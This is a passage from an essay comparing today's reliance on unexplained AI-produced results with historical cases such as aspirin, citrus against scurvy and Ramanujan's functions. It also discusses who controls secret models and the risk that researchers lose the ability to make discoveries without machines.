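Most results from AI systems would also remain usable without the machine, so in this respect little has changed. The situation is different when people have to ask the machine each time, but this depends on the company's choice, because releasing the model would also give others the means to produce the answers themselves.

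The second difference is less clear. Bayer controlled access to aspirin without fully understanding it, much as the owner of an opaque model controls access to the model. Bayer's control ended because its patents ran out and other chemists could follow the recipe. A company that keeps its model secret has no fixed date when its control will end.

Speed has changed in some fields. People have often waited a long time for explanations:

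| Result | Known from | Explained | Years | Who could produce it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | 1824 | 112 | Engine builders |
| Citrus for scurvy | 1747 | 1932 | 185 | Anyone with fresh lemons |
| Aspirin | 1897 | 1971 | 74 | Chemists |
| Mock theta functions | 1920 | 2002 | 82 | Mathematicians, from the examples |

These cases are famous, so they are not a fair sample, and their dates are all debatable. But they make it hard to believe that people in the past explained things before relying on them. Many more new results now need explaining at once. Ramanujan filled his notebooks over about 16 years, while OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in a day. Machines may also help people explain results faster. The change is smaller in medicine, because a machine-designed drug has to go through the same years of trials as any other.

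Premise 5 depends most on the fourth difference, which is at present an assumption. Chemists who had not invented aspirin could still invent other drugs, and mathematicians kept proving theorems after Ramanujan died. Today's researchers can also still make discoveries without AI. The forecast that they will lose this ability is plausible if students stop practising and employers stop paying for slower human work.

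People might be slow to notice if researchers lost the ability to make discoveries without a machine. The navy's lime juice was almost useless against scurvy for years before anyone found out, because on short voyages nobody needed it to work. A laboratory that always had a machine would likewise have no occasion to discover the problem, unless it sometimes gave its staff a problem to solve with the machine switched off.
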